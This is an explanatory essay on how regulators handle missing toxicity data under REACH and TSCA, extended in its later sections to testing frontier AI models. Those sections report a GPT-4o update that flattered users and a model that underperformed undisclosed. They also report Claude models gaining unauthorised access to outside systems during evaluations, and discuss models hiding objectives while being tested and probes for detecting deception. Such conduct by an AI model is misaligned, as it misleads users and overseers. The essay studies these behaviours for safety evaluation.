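Some chemicals reach the European market without being registered. In 2024 inspectors in the EU and neighbouring countries made 2,603 checks on imports. One in three of the substances they examined in mixtures, such as paints or cleaning products, had no registration, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). The rate was 7% among substances imported on their own, according to 3E's *Concerning REACH Violations* (2026). An importer of a pure chemical knows what it is buying, but an importer of paint may not know what the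 paint contains or that each ingredient can need its own registration.

These checks were also targeted, so the warning about ECHA's failure rates applies here. ECHA's *FORUM REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) said the results of an earlier round of inspections didn't necessarily represent the whole market.

At the border, the "no data, no market" rule can keep products off the market. When inspectors caught a faulty product before customs had released it, they almost always refused it entry or let it in only after the importer had fixed the problem. ECHA lacks this power over a registered chemical with a bad dossier.

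When Britain left the EU, it kept the text of REACH, including the rule in Article 5, but lost access to the studies that companies had filed in Helsinki. It let companies carry over their European registrations and supply the data later, then postponed the deadlines more than once. HSE reported that most of its dossiers still contained "little data" at the end of 2025. The British version of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires HSE to check a fifth of the dossiers in each of three groups, by 2027, 2030 and 2035 respectively.

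Most of these chemicals have already been assessed, in studies that exist in Europe. The studies belong to groups of companies that would charge for their use in Britain, and the British chemical industry's trade association called the exercise a "hugely expensive duplication". The government has been looking for a model that requires less duplication. Giving the British regulator access to existing evidence would cost less than producing it from scratch, but the lack of access is a more serious problem in an emergency than it sounds. If a solvent leaked into a British river, HSE might first have to ask someone else for information about its effects.

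### What the data led to, and what they cost

REACH has produced a great deal of information that was new or that companies had kept to themselves. Between 2021 and 2025, ECHA adopted 1,198 decisions that required 6,693 pieces of information, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*. The EPA required tests for far fewer chemicals in the first three decades of TSCA.

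Authorities use the data to decide which chemicals need further action and which don't. In 2025 ECHA screened 119 substances that companies had newly registered at more than 100 tonnes, or had moved up into that range. It found that 18 might need an official EU-wide hazard classification or a restriction. For three groups of chemicals it had earlier suspected, new information from compliance checks led it to conclude that no further action was needed.

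Some of the chemicals turn out to be more dangerous than they were labelled. In 2025, ECHA's risk committee adopted 41 opinions on how to classify the hazards of industrial chemicals, pesticides and disinfectants. In Britain, HSE has finished evaluating N-butylbenzenesulphonamide and is preparing a proposal to classify it as harmful to fertility. The EU has restricted or is restricting microplastics, formaldehyde in consumer goods, and lead in ammunition and fishing tackle, among other things.

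It is hard to say how much of this REACH caused. Europe restricted dangerous chemicals before 2007, and authorities knew lead was dangerous long before anyone filed a dossier on it. REACH's contribution is clearest for chemicals that nobody worried about until a required study found a hazard, but no one seems to have counted those separately.

Authorities are slow to act on evidence, as one would expect when they have the burden of persuasion. By late 2018 national officials had finished in-depth evaluations of 94 suspect chemicals and concluded that existing uses of 46 were unsafe. They had begun measures to control the risk for only 12 of those 46. In January 2023 five countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS, a family of extremely long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. ECHA's committees were still working on their opinions at the end of 2025. That proposal and one on chromium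 compounds took so much of the committees' time that they delivered no opinion on any restriction that year.

Companies pay for most of the system. Around the time the EU adopted REACH, a common estimate was that it would cost them about €5 billion over 11 years, though other studies produced very different figures. Advocates expected health care savings to be several times larger. That prediction is hard to check because health records don't show which cancers were prevented.

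Safety data requirements also harm animals, because studies on reproduction and long-term toxicity use rats, rabbits and fish, often in large numbers. The EU tries to limit this by making companies share their studies and by allowing new tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. Those rules help less when there are two regulators. For one tin compound, a company sent the same testing proposal to both ECHA and HSE. HSE asked for a test on cells in a dish, while ECHA asked for one on live animals. The company did the animal study, and HSE accepted it. If HSE had held to the wording of its request, the company would have had to do both tests.

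Companies registered 362 substances in Europe for the first time in 2025, close to the average for the previous few years, compared with 42 new chemicals that companies reported starting to make or import commercially in the United States. The two figures measure different things, because a substance can be new to the European register when its sales first pass one tonne, or when a company starts importing something that has been sold elsewhere for decades. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the idea that requiring data up front must stop innovation. Under REACH, a company knows what it has to file and can expect an answer in three weeks.

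This predictability is also industry's main argument for leaving REACH as it is. Companies spent more than ten years and a lot of money registering their chemicals, and changing the requirements would make them reopen files they had considered closed. They can add that the law already requires them to supply adequate data and lets national authorities punish those who don't. On this view, the remedy for bad dossiers is more enforcement, and a new law would burden careful companies along with careless ones. This argument has some merit, but about 30 national authorities have been able to enforce the law since 2007, and the Commission was still calling non-compliance an urgent problem in 2018.

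### The revision that the Commission dropped

In 2020 the Commission announced that it would revise REACH. Its plans would have extended registration to polymers and changed the procedures for registration and authorisation. It discussed other ideas with governments and companies, including a time limit on registrations, so that dossiers would need renewing, and a power for ECHA to revoke a company's registration number if the company persistently failed to comply. That power would have closed the gap ECHA had pointed out in 2019. A company with a bad dossier would have risked losing access to the market, as the heading of Article 5 seems to imply.

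The Commission postponed the proposal several times. On 26 September 2025 its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the analysis behind planned laws, rejected the first version. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament there would be no proposal. She said companies needed legal certainty and this was the wrong time to reopen the law, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Several member states, notably Germany, had pressed for that outcome.

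The Commission now plans to "simplify" REACH by amending its annexes, which it can do without a full vote of Parliament. Because the annexes list the required tests, the Commission could still use this route to demand more data on chemicals in the lowest tonnage bands, where the requirements are thinnest. It almost certainly couldn't use it to give ECHA the power to revoke registrations, since that would mean changing the body of the law. Roswall also mentioned enforcement measures but gave no details. ECHA's latest five-year report on REACH, published in June 2026, again listed poor data and late updates among the problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

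## Assumptions and substitutes that fill missing toxicity data

When a company lacks a study that REACH requires, it can often submit an argument or a prediction instead. When US regulators assess polluted air or a waste site, they usually leave untested chemicals out of the calculation, which has the same effect as counting their risk as zero.

### Chemicals that count as zero

*Science and Decisions*, the National Academies' 2009 report that criticised the EPA's slow assessments, objected to this practice and called it a *missing default*. The National Academies had introduced that term in 1994 for an assumption that assessors make without stating or defending it. Analysts in every field make such assumptions. If they know nothing about how two quantities are related, they often treat the two as independent, which assumes a correlation of exactly 0 when it could be anything from −1 to 1.

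With few exceptions, such as dioxin-like chemicals, the EPA's air, drinking-water and hazardous-waste programmes treated a chemical without adequate studies as though it posed no risk that needed regulating, even if nobody had decided it was safe. An assessor who found no adequate study in people or animals put the chemical in the category "inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential". The EPA then did not estimate how cancer risk rises with dose, so the chemical had no potency figure.

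To estimate the cancer risk at a waste site, an analyst multiplies each chemical's potency by people's exposure to it and adds up the results. If the site contains 20 chemicals and only five have potency figures, the total is the same as if the other 15 weren't there. An official who compares clean-up plans by that total has no reason to prefer a plan that removes those 15. For new chemicals, by contrast, TSCA now requires the EPA to issue an order when it has too little information.

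The committee wanted the EPA to replace the zero with an explicit estimate. Assessors would start with the range of potencies among tested chemicals, including the share with no potency, and use it like a base rate. They would then narrow the range using the chemical's structure, short-term tests and data on closely related chemicals. The committee warned that the estimates could be too high if toxicologists had chosen chemicals for long studies because they already looked dangerous. It thought there were too few data to build a range for some harms, such as damage to the developing brain. It expected a full system to take 10 to 20 years.

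The EPA has run automated cell tests on thousands of chemicals, and in 2024 it published a method for setting a limit from a five-day rat study that measures changes in gene activity. This is much quicker than a two-year study, but somebody still has to run it for each chemical.

*A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (2023) says that most chemicals on the US market still lacked enough data to identify their harms. It adds that further study usually uncovers more risks, though scientists rarely choose chemicals for further study at random. One of its examples, the PCBs once common in electrical equipment, is more a case of ignored evidence than of missing data. Companies went on using PCBs widely until the late 1970s, despite evidence from the 1930s that they harmed workers.

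### Dividing by ten

If a chemical has at least one good study, regulators can allow for the missing ones by dividing a dose from that study by *uncertainty factors*. For example, if the highest dose that did not harm rats was 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, regulators divide by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again in case some people are more sensitive than others. The limit is then 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. If nobody has studied the chemical's effects on reproduction, they may divide by another 10, which lowers the limit to 0.01. They can apply further factors if the study was too short or if even its lowest dose did some harm.

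The factors of 10 are round numbers, and better data can replace them. The EPA lowered the combined factor for boron from 100 to 66, which raised the limit by about half, because it had measurements of how fast the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women remove boron from the body. For pesticides, a 1996 law requires an extra factor of 10 to protect infants and children unless the EPA has enough evidence to choose another value. The National Academies cited a review in which the EPA found the full factor unnecessary in 48 of 59 cases. Environmentalists worried that officials would drop the factors based on a "scrap of evidence".

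The choice of factors can affect a limit as much as the study does. For example, two evaluations of the same MCHM data produced different limits because they used different factors.

A factor for missing studies gives a company a reason to test. If it pays for the reproduction study and the result is clean, its limit can rise from 0.01 to 0.1 milligrams. But the EPA caps the combined factor at 3,000, which in the example would produce a very strict limit of about 0.003 milligrams. If the gaps called for a factor of 10,000, the EPA would set no limit of this kind. The scientific reason for the cap is that a limit based on so many guesses means little. However, a programme that counts a chemical without a limit as zero then treats the worst-studied chemicals most leniently.

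The method also needs the 10 milligrams to start from. For a chemical that nobody has tested, there is no dose to divide.

### A limit without a study

When a chemical lacks toxicity data, regulators can use the *threshold of toxicological concern*, an intake level based on doses of other chemicals. They use it mainly for traces, such as a flavouring or a substance that seeps from packaging into food. If people take in less than the threshold, regulators treat the risk as low without asking for a full set of tests, but they require data if people take in more.

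The toxicologist Ian Munro and his colleagues derived the main thresholds in 1996 from animal studies of 613 chemicals. They sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure, using a decision tree that Cramer, Ford and Hall had published in 1978. For each class, they found the no-effect dose that about 95% of the chemicals met or exceeded, divided it by 100 for the usual two safety factors of 10, and multiplied the result by an adult body weight of 60 kilograms. For Class III, the no-effect dose was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which gives 0.0015 milligrams per kilogram after the division and a threshold of 90 micrograms a day.

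| Class | Structure | Chemicals studied | No-effect dose used, mg per kg a day | Threshold, micrograms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Simple, and easy for the body to break down | 137 | 3.0 | 1,800 |
| II | In between | 28 | 0.91 | 540 |
| III | Suggests toxicity, or gives no reason to presume safety | 448 | 0.15 | 90 |

Two groups have lower limits. Organophosphates and carbamates, which include many insecticides that attack the nervous system, have a limit of 18 micrograms a day. A chemical whose structure suggests it damages DNA has a limit of 0.15 micrograms a day. Toxicologists derived that figure from animal studies of several hundred carcinogens, extrapolating in a straight line down to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.

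Some carcinogens are so potent that even 0.15 micrograms could be too much, so the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) excludes their families, such as chemicals resembling aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It also excludes metals and other inorganic substances, proteins, steroids, nanomaterials, radioactive substances and chemicals that build up in the body. The original data represent most of these poorly, or the usual factors don't fit them. A regulator also needs to know the chemical's structure and how much of it people take in.

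By design, about one chemical in 20 is more toxic than the figure for its class allows, but such a chemical can still have a safety margin. For example, a Class III chemical with a no-effect dose of 0.05 milligrams would have a margin of 33 at the threshold, instead of the intended 100. The Class II figure is the least reliable, because the bottom 5% of 28 chemicals is only one or two chemicals.

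Many ordinary exposures exceed the thresholds. At the official limit set after the Elk River spill, a pregnant woman would have taken in about 0.04 milligrams of MCHM per kilogram of body weight a day. The highest threshold, for Class I, is about 0.03, so the method would not have supported calling the water safe whichever class MCHM belonged to. But the thresholds assume lifetime exposure, and the agencies had set their limit for a short emergency.

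### Predicting from similar chemicals

*Read-across* means predicting an untested substance's properties from tests on a similar substance. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (Hartung and Rovida, 2025) distinguishes two forms. A company can use one well-studied similar substance, called an analogue, or place the chemical in a group and look for a trend. For example, if toxicity rises steadily as a family's carbon chains get longer, tests on the shortest and longest members help predict the toxicity of those in between.

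A prediction based on related chemicals can be more reliable than an animal test that is poor at detecting the harm. Warfarin, a blood thinner and rat poison, harms the human fetus in ways that standard animal tests don't readily detect. According to *Grouping and read-across (human health)* (Cartlidge, 2025), ECHA's risk committee classified a group of related rat poisons as harmful to the unborn too, because they block the same enzyme. An animal study that found no such harm from one of those poisons would have been falsely reassuring.

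Chemicals with similar structures can also differ in toxicity. Benzene causes leukaemia. Toluene differs from it by one small group of atoms, but the National Toxicology Program found no evidence that toluene caused cancer in two-year studies of rats and mice. The body alters the extra group first and turns most of the toluene into something it can easily excrete. Differences like this are why ECHA often wants evidence about how the body processes each chemical, as well as a comparison of their structures.

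REACH allows other substitutes for a test. A computer model fitted to data on tested chemicals can predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure, a method toxicologists call QSAR. The model is less reliable for structures unlike those in its data. A company can also combine several incomplete sources in a "weight of evidence" argument, or claim a *waiver* by arguing that a test is impossible or unnecessary. For example, a strong acid is already known to burn skin, so testing it on an animal's skin is unnecessary. A waiver can leave a hazard unassessed, so it needs a sound reason.

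ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* (2026) gives the shares of information requirements that companies met in each way, in registrations from 2008 to July 2025:

| Method | Share |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 31.9% |
| Read-across | 24.4% |
| Waivers | 6.4% |
| Weight of evidence | 3.2% |
| Computer prediction from structure | 2.7% |

Companies used substitutes more often than experiments, and about half the experiments predated REACH. Substitutes were most common in place of expensive studies of long-term harm. Cartlidge estimated that about 75% of dossiers use read-across at least once.

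Cartlidge, who works for ECHA, reported that read-across "often" fails compliance checks, but gave no percentage. The usual faults are that the company has not properly identified one of the chemicals, has no data to support the claim of similarity, or relies on a weak study of the similar chemical. When companies' proposals for long studies relied on read-across, ECHA accepted about half, and it accepted those based on groups of chemicals more often than those based on a single analogue. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* (Ball et al., 2016) had earlier reported a similar result, with ECHA approving 50 of 81 proposals involving read-across at least in part.

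Even these approvals were provisional. ECHA often reminded companies that it had approved only the testing plan, and that they would have to review the prediction once the new data arrived. The rate can't be applied to finished dossiers, because a company that proposes a test is at least offering to produce some evidence. Most dossiers have never had a compliance check, so nobody knows how many of their predictions would pass one.

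Predicting toxicity reliably for a group of chemicals still takes substantial testing. As a rule of thumb, ECHA wants real data from the group's members for 30% to 50% of the long-term studies. For ten chemicals that each need one such study, this means three to five studies, which saves at least half the animals. Poor predictions save fewer animals, as ECHA may reject them and require more tests. ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023) found that the number of animal studies on long-term effects had grown, mainly because ECHA had demanded them after rejecting companies' substitutes.

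Computer models and cell tests can't yet fill gaps in toxicity data by themselves. They have largely replaced animal tests for skin and eye irritation, where scientists understand the biology well. For long-term animal studies, ECHA accepts them only as support for another argument. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) describes replacing animal tests for repeated-dose and reproductive toxicity as "highly challenging". Cell tests show changes in cells rather than symptoms in an animal, so regulators would have to change how they judge safety as well as which tests they accept.

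### Bisphenol A and its replacements

Treating an untested chemical's toxicity as zero does the most damage when a company is choosing between two chemicals. Suppose a well-studied solvent will cause an estimated 10 cancers. The untested alternative has no potency figure, so switching appears to prevent all 10. Now suppose that, based on similar chemicals, the alternative has a 30% chance of causing 40 cancers and a 70% chance of causing none. It would cause 12 on average, so switching would make things slightly worse. Campaigners and regulators use the term *regrettable substitution* for replacing a chemical with one that is as bad or worse.

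The usual example is bisphenol A (BPA), which imitates the hormone oestrogen and which manufacturers used in hard plastic bottles, food can linings and till receipt coatings. From about 2008, as governments began to ban it from baby bottles, companies sold more and more products as "BPA-free". Some of them contained bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which have nearly the same structure but which toxicologists had studied far less.

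In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of bisphenol S and bisphenol F, two replacements for BPA, and found that both were hormonally active. In cell tests, bisphenol F was on average about as potent an oestrogen as BPA, and bisphenol S about a third as potent. In January 2023 ECHA added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern because it is toxic to reproduction and disrupts hormones. The EU's ban on BPA in materials that touch food, adopted in December 2024, also covers other bisphenols that the EU has officially classified as hazardous for similar reasons.

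None of this proves that the replacements did more harm than BPA would have. Scientists still dispute how dangerous BPA is at the levels people encounter. In 2023 EFSA cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment thought the cut far too large. The label "BPA-free" was true, but it was poor evidence of safety, because bisphenol S lacked bad reports mostly for want of studies.

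Read-across would have given a better starting estimate. The EPA showed this in 2014, when it compared BPA with 19 possible replacements in till receipts. It filled many of the data gaps with data from similar chemicals and computer predictions, and could not identify a clearly safer replacement. A company using this approach might still have dropped BPA, but it would have had good reason to test bisphenol S before switching to it or to look for a chemical from another family.

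### How cautious a default should be

Regulators who replace a zero with a number must choose between the most likely value and a deliberately high one. Two appendices to the 1994 report took opposite sides. In the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, the risk analyst Adam Finkel argued that defaults should be both scientifically plausible and "conservative", meaning more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. He compared this to catching a plane. A traveller who would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late allows for a long queue at the desk, even though there may be none.

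Finkel also made a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on any preference for safety. Suppose an assessor's middle estimate of a risk is 1, and the uncertainty is a factor of 10 in either direction. The risk can't fall below zero, but it could be very large. If the uncertainty has the skewed shape common in such estimates, the average is about 14, and the assessor is 90% sure that the risk is below 19. The middle estimate therefore badly understates the average, which is what the threshold formula needs, and an estimate that looks very cautious may be only a little above the average. This partly answers the objection that cautious assumptions compound, but only where the uncertainty is that wide.

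Roger McClellan, a toxicologist, and Warner North, a decision analyst, replied to Finkel in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults but objected to using caution as the test for replacing them. As they read Finkel's proposal, new science that lowered a risk estimate could replace a default only by showing that the default was implausible. Companies would then have little reason to pay for research.

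McClellan and North used formaldehyde as an example. Using default assumptions, the EPA had put the upper limit on the cancer risk from breathing 1 part per million at 1.6%. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the DNA of rats lowered that limit to 0.28%, and measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.033%, about a fiftieth of the original figure. McClellan and North also thought that officials should see the range of possible risks and how likely each was. In their analogy, a traveller would want to know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes and has less than a 5% chance of taking over an hour, so that she could decide how early to leave.

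An official who receives the whole range can calculate the average and apply whatever caution the law requires, so McClellan and North have the better case on that point. But their approach needs a lot of data, and an official with a hundred poorly studied chemicals may have to work with one number for each. Both sides were mostly arguing about chemicals that had at least one animal study. While untested chemicals count as zero, a more cautious default for tested ones can make things worse by making an untested substitute look better in comparison.

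The 2009 committee combined parts of both positions. It advised the EPA to keep a default unless an alternative was "clearly superior", and to report other comparably plausible estimates alongside it. It also asked the EPA to say in advance what evidence would be enough to replace each default, so that companies would know which studies were worth paying for. One member objected to the idea that assessors use defaults when they have no information. The assumption that tumours in rodents are relevant to people, for instance, is based on decades of comparisons between rodents and people.

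In November 2025 the EPA published a list of the default values it uses for new chemicals. These cover releases into the environment and workers' exposure, but not toxicity (EPA, 2025). If a company doesn't say what containers it will ship a chemical in, or how much residue will stay in its equipment before cleaning, the EPA assumes a figure instead of treating the missing value as zero. The company can send data to try to improve on that figure.

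Bergeson & Campbell, the law firm that employs Engler, welcomed the list but pointed out that the models and scenarios behind it had been available for years. In *EPA Publishes Default Values Used in New Chemical Risk Assessments under TSCA*, the firm says the harder question is when the EPA will depart from its defaults, because the agency has not explained what evidence it considers adequate. Some companies have submitted their own data on releases and exposure, but the EPA used the generic figures anyway.

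## Untested capabilities in AI models and tests that cannot rule out danger

A chemical's structure stays the same after toxicologists test it, but the developer of an AI model can train it further, connect it to new tools or give it new kinds of work, so a test result can stop applying within months. A test also becomes less informative once a model completes every task in it, because the score no longer shows how much more the model could do. Both problems are worst for *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, because there is nothing more capable to compare them with.

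### How a hazard stays unassessed

For some abilities, nobody has a hard enough test. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had completed, and METR could not set a limit without writing harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the trend among earlier models and on a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

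Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in February 2026, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. People who use a model every day know a lot about it, but these 16 work at the same company and use it for similar things, so their answers are not independent. METR (2026) also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report.

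In other cases a suitable test exists, but nobody has run it on the model. People then have to infer its abilities from those of related models, much as a chemical company does in read-across. The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro was about whether tests of a sister model were an adequate substitute. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on trends among earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

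This kind of inference is reasonable when a new model is a small step beyond the last one, but the size of the step depends on the measure. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model for internal use only, which it called Model 2. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equated that lead to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Someone who knew only the index would have underestimated the ability that matters most for automating research.

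An evaluator can also run the right test on the right model but do too little elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Suppose a model completes a difficult planning task in 10% of its attempts. An evaluator who gives it one attempt will probably record a failure, while 20 independent attempts give about an 88% chance of at least one success. Better instructions, more computing time and suitable software tools can make a similar difference. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it had only a few weeks and ran the model with simple software. It warned that more elicitation would probably raise the scores. OpenAI did much more elicitation on gpt-oss, retraining the model on dangerous material.

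Sometimes the developer changes the model after testing it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI had tested the update and the scores looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. A few testers had said the model's manner seemed slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

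The last kind of gap is a setting that nobody has examined. Developers usually test a model before they release it to the public, but their own staff may already be using it to write code and run experiments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An *agent* is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. METR (2026) now prefers to assess a whole company at intervals rather than test a single model just before its release.

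A model can also affect real systems while it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations that Anthropic believed were cut off from the internet. A misconfiguration had left them online, and in four cases Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search did not cover a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The larger scan is much better evidence that there were no other incidents this serious, partly because it found all four known cases again. But those cases came from the same group of evaluations, so they are only weak evidence that the scan would find a different kind of incident.

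Safeguards can go unexamined too. Anthropic relies on *classifiers*, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, to stop people from using its models to make weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed a gap in this protection that it had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. Any risk estimate Anthropic made in those months assumed protection that was partly missing.

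### Which dangers the policies list

By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies on how they would test for severe dangers and respond to them. METR compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The following totals count the dangers named in each policy.

| Danger | Policies that name it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or similar weapons | 11 |
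| Cyberattacks, including malicious software | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |

*Misalignment* here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The counts depend slightly on interpretation, because one company lists "advanced autonomy", which could belong in either of two rows. They also cover only what the policies promise, and a developer can test for a danger its policy omits or test badly for one it names. Only seven of the twelve policies address elicitation.

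Google DeepMind and the chip maker NVIDIA are the two companies that name manipulation as a danger. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the group would have scored 54%, so known methods could close much of the shortfall. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Their policies therefore have the same weakness as the 1930 table of refrigerant hazards, which had no column for ozone damage. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, and they measure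 written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

### What a passed test leaves open

A single success shows that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks one requires confidence that the test would have found it. Showing that a model has no hidden aim is even harder, because a model with such an aim may have a reason to conceal it.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, base their argument on this difference. Suppose two models give the same harmless answers throughout an evaluation. One has no hidden objective, while the other has one but recognises the test and behaves well until it ends. An evaluator who sees only the answers cannot tell the models apart. More questions of the same kind would not help, and neither would better elicitation if the model could still recognise the test.

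Real models don't recognise every test, and a model with a hidden objective might reveal it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such an objective, and a 30% chance that an evaluation would expose it. If a model without one would always pass, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 7%. Behavioural tests can therefore provide some evidence that a hidden objective is absent, but Seth and Sankarapu are right that the tests can't verify its absence, which a developer would need to do to rule out the danger.

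They consider behavioural tests enough to show that a capability is present and to set limits on bias or on robustness to specified inputs, but not enough to show that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive. Their list of claims omits the absence of a capability, which is what most dangerous-capability tests are supposed to support. Elsewhere they accept that tests can often establish narrow limits on capability, but doubt that tests can establish limits on catastrophic capabilities.

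A low score shows a lack of ability only if the model did its best. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it. Retraining a model on the task makes it harder for an existing ability to stay hidden, which is one reason to trust the gpt-oss results more than those from an ordinary set of questions. Retraining can't reveal a model's aims in the same way, because the evaluator doesn't know what to train for.

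Seth and Sankarapu therefore want evaluators to look inside models as well. One method uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes detected between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, more than 99% of the flagged answers would be honest. The study's researchers had also staged the deception themselves, so they knew which answers to train the probe on, whereas an evaluator looking for an unknown aim has no such examples.

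They acknowledge the risk of replacing one kind of weak assurance with another that only looks more scientific. They propose combining three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model's internal activity to see if its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. If outside evaluators can't reproduce such results reliably, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims. That condition is sensible, since they also say these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

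Others reply that nobody needs to know a model's aims if the surrounding controls would stop it from doing harm. Seth and Sankarapu answer that whether the controls would work is a separate question. Controls limit the danger only while they work, and a developer that claims a model has no dangerous aims must still support that claim.

The paper also tries to measure how much more laws and standards expect than evaluators can check. Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 laws, standards and voluntary schemes by comparing the access to a model that each one's accepted evidence assumes with the access that outside evaluators normally get. They used green for claims that evaluators can routinely check, amber for claims that they could check under special arrangements, and red for claims that would need access nobody currently provides at scale. Only Singapore's testing scheme came out partly green, because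 most of its claims concern things that a test can measure directly.

The colours are not a reliable ranking:

- They checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and took the rest from secondary sources.
- California's law on frontier models, SB 53, and the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have the same access code, but one is red and the other amber. Under the paper's own formula they should match.
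- The text counts four red entries and the table contains three, apparently because the text counts a vetoed Californian bill twice.
- They write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, whereas Stelling and colleagues cite a section that allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Their measure of what evaluators can see is also dated, because it uses the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. None of this weakens the argument about hidden objectives, which does not depend on their coding of laws.

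### Acting before the answer is in

Developers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by the time they want to release it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each faced this uncertainty about biological weapons, and both chose to act as though their models had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's policy at the time set out tiers of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. The developer therefore had both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, but it was also the only judge of whether it had met them.

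Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger this rule. In Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial, participants with only internet resources scored an average of 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The trial was small, so each average was uncertain by about 13 percentage points. A written plan also may not lead to a working weapon, since laboratory work can fail in ways that the plan doesn't reveal. The result was concerning, but it did not establish that the model would significantly help a real attacker.

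On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that requires them, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It added classifiers that check requests and answers in real time for a narrow range of weapons-related content, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them. To make the model harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held it and required a second person to approve sensitive actions. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. It kept the option of relaxing the safeguards on Opus 4 if later work showed that the model was below the threshold.

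OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. The agent combined two earlier products, a research tool and a system that operates a web browser, and could also run code. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological capability, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent reached that level. OpenAI's policy defined "High" as giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that earlier in the year the company had described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices in this way.

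OpenAI added safeguards because of that classification. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model then checked whether the content was dangerous. The company could ban users who tried to misuse the agent, and it paid outsiders to look for weaknesses.

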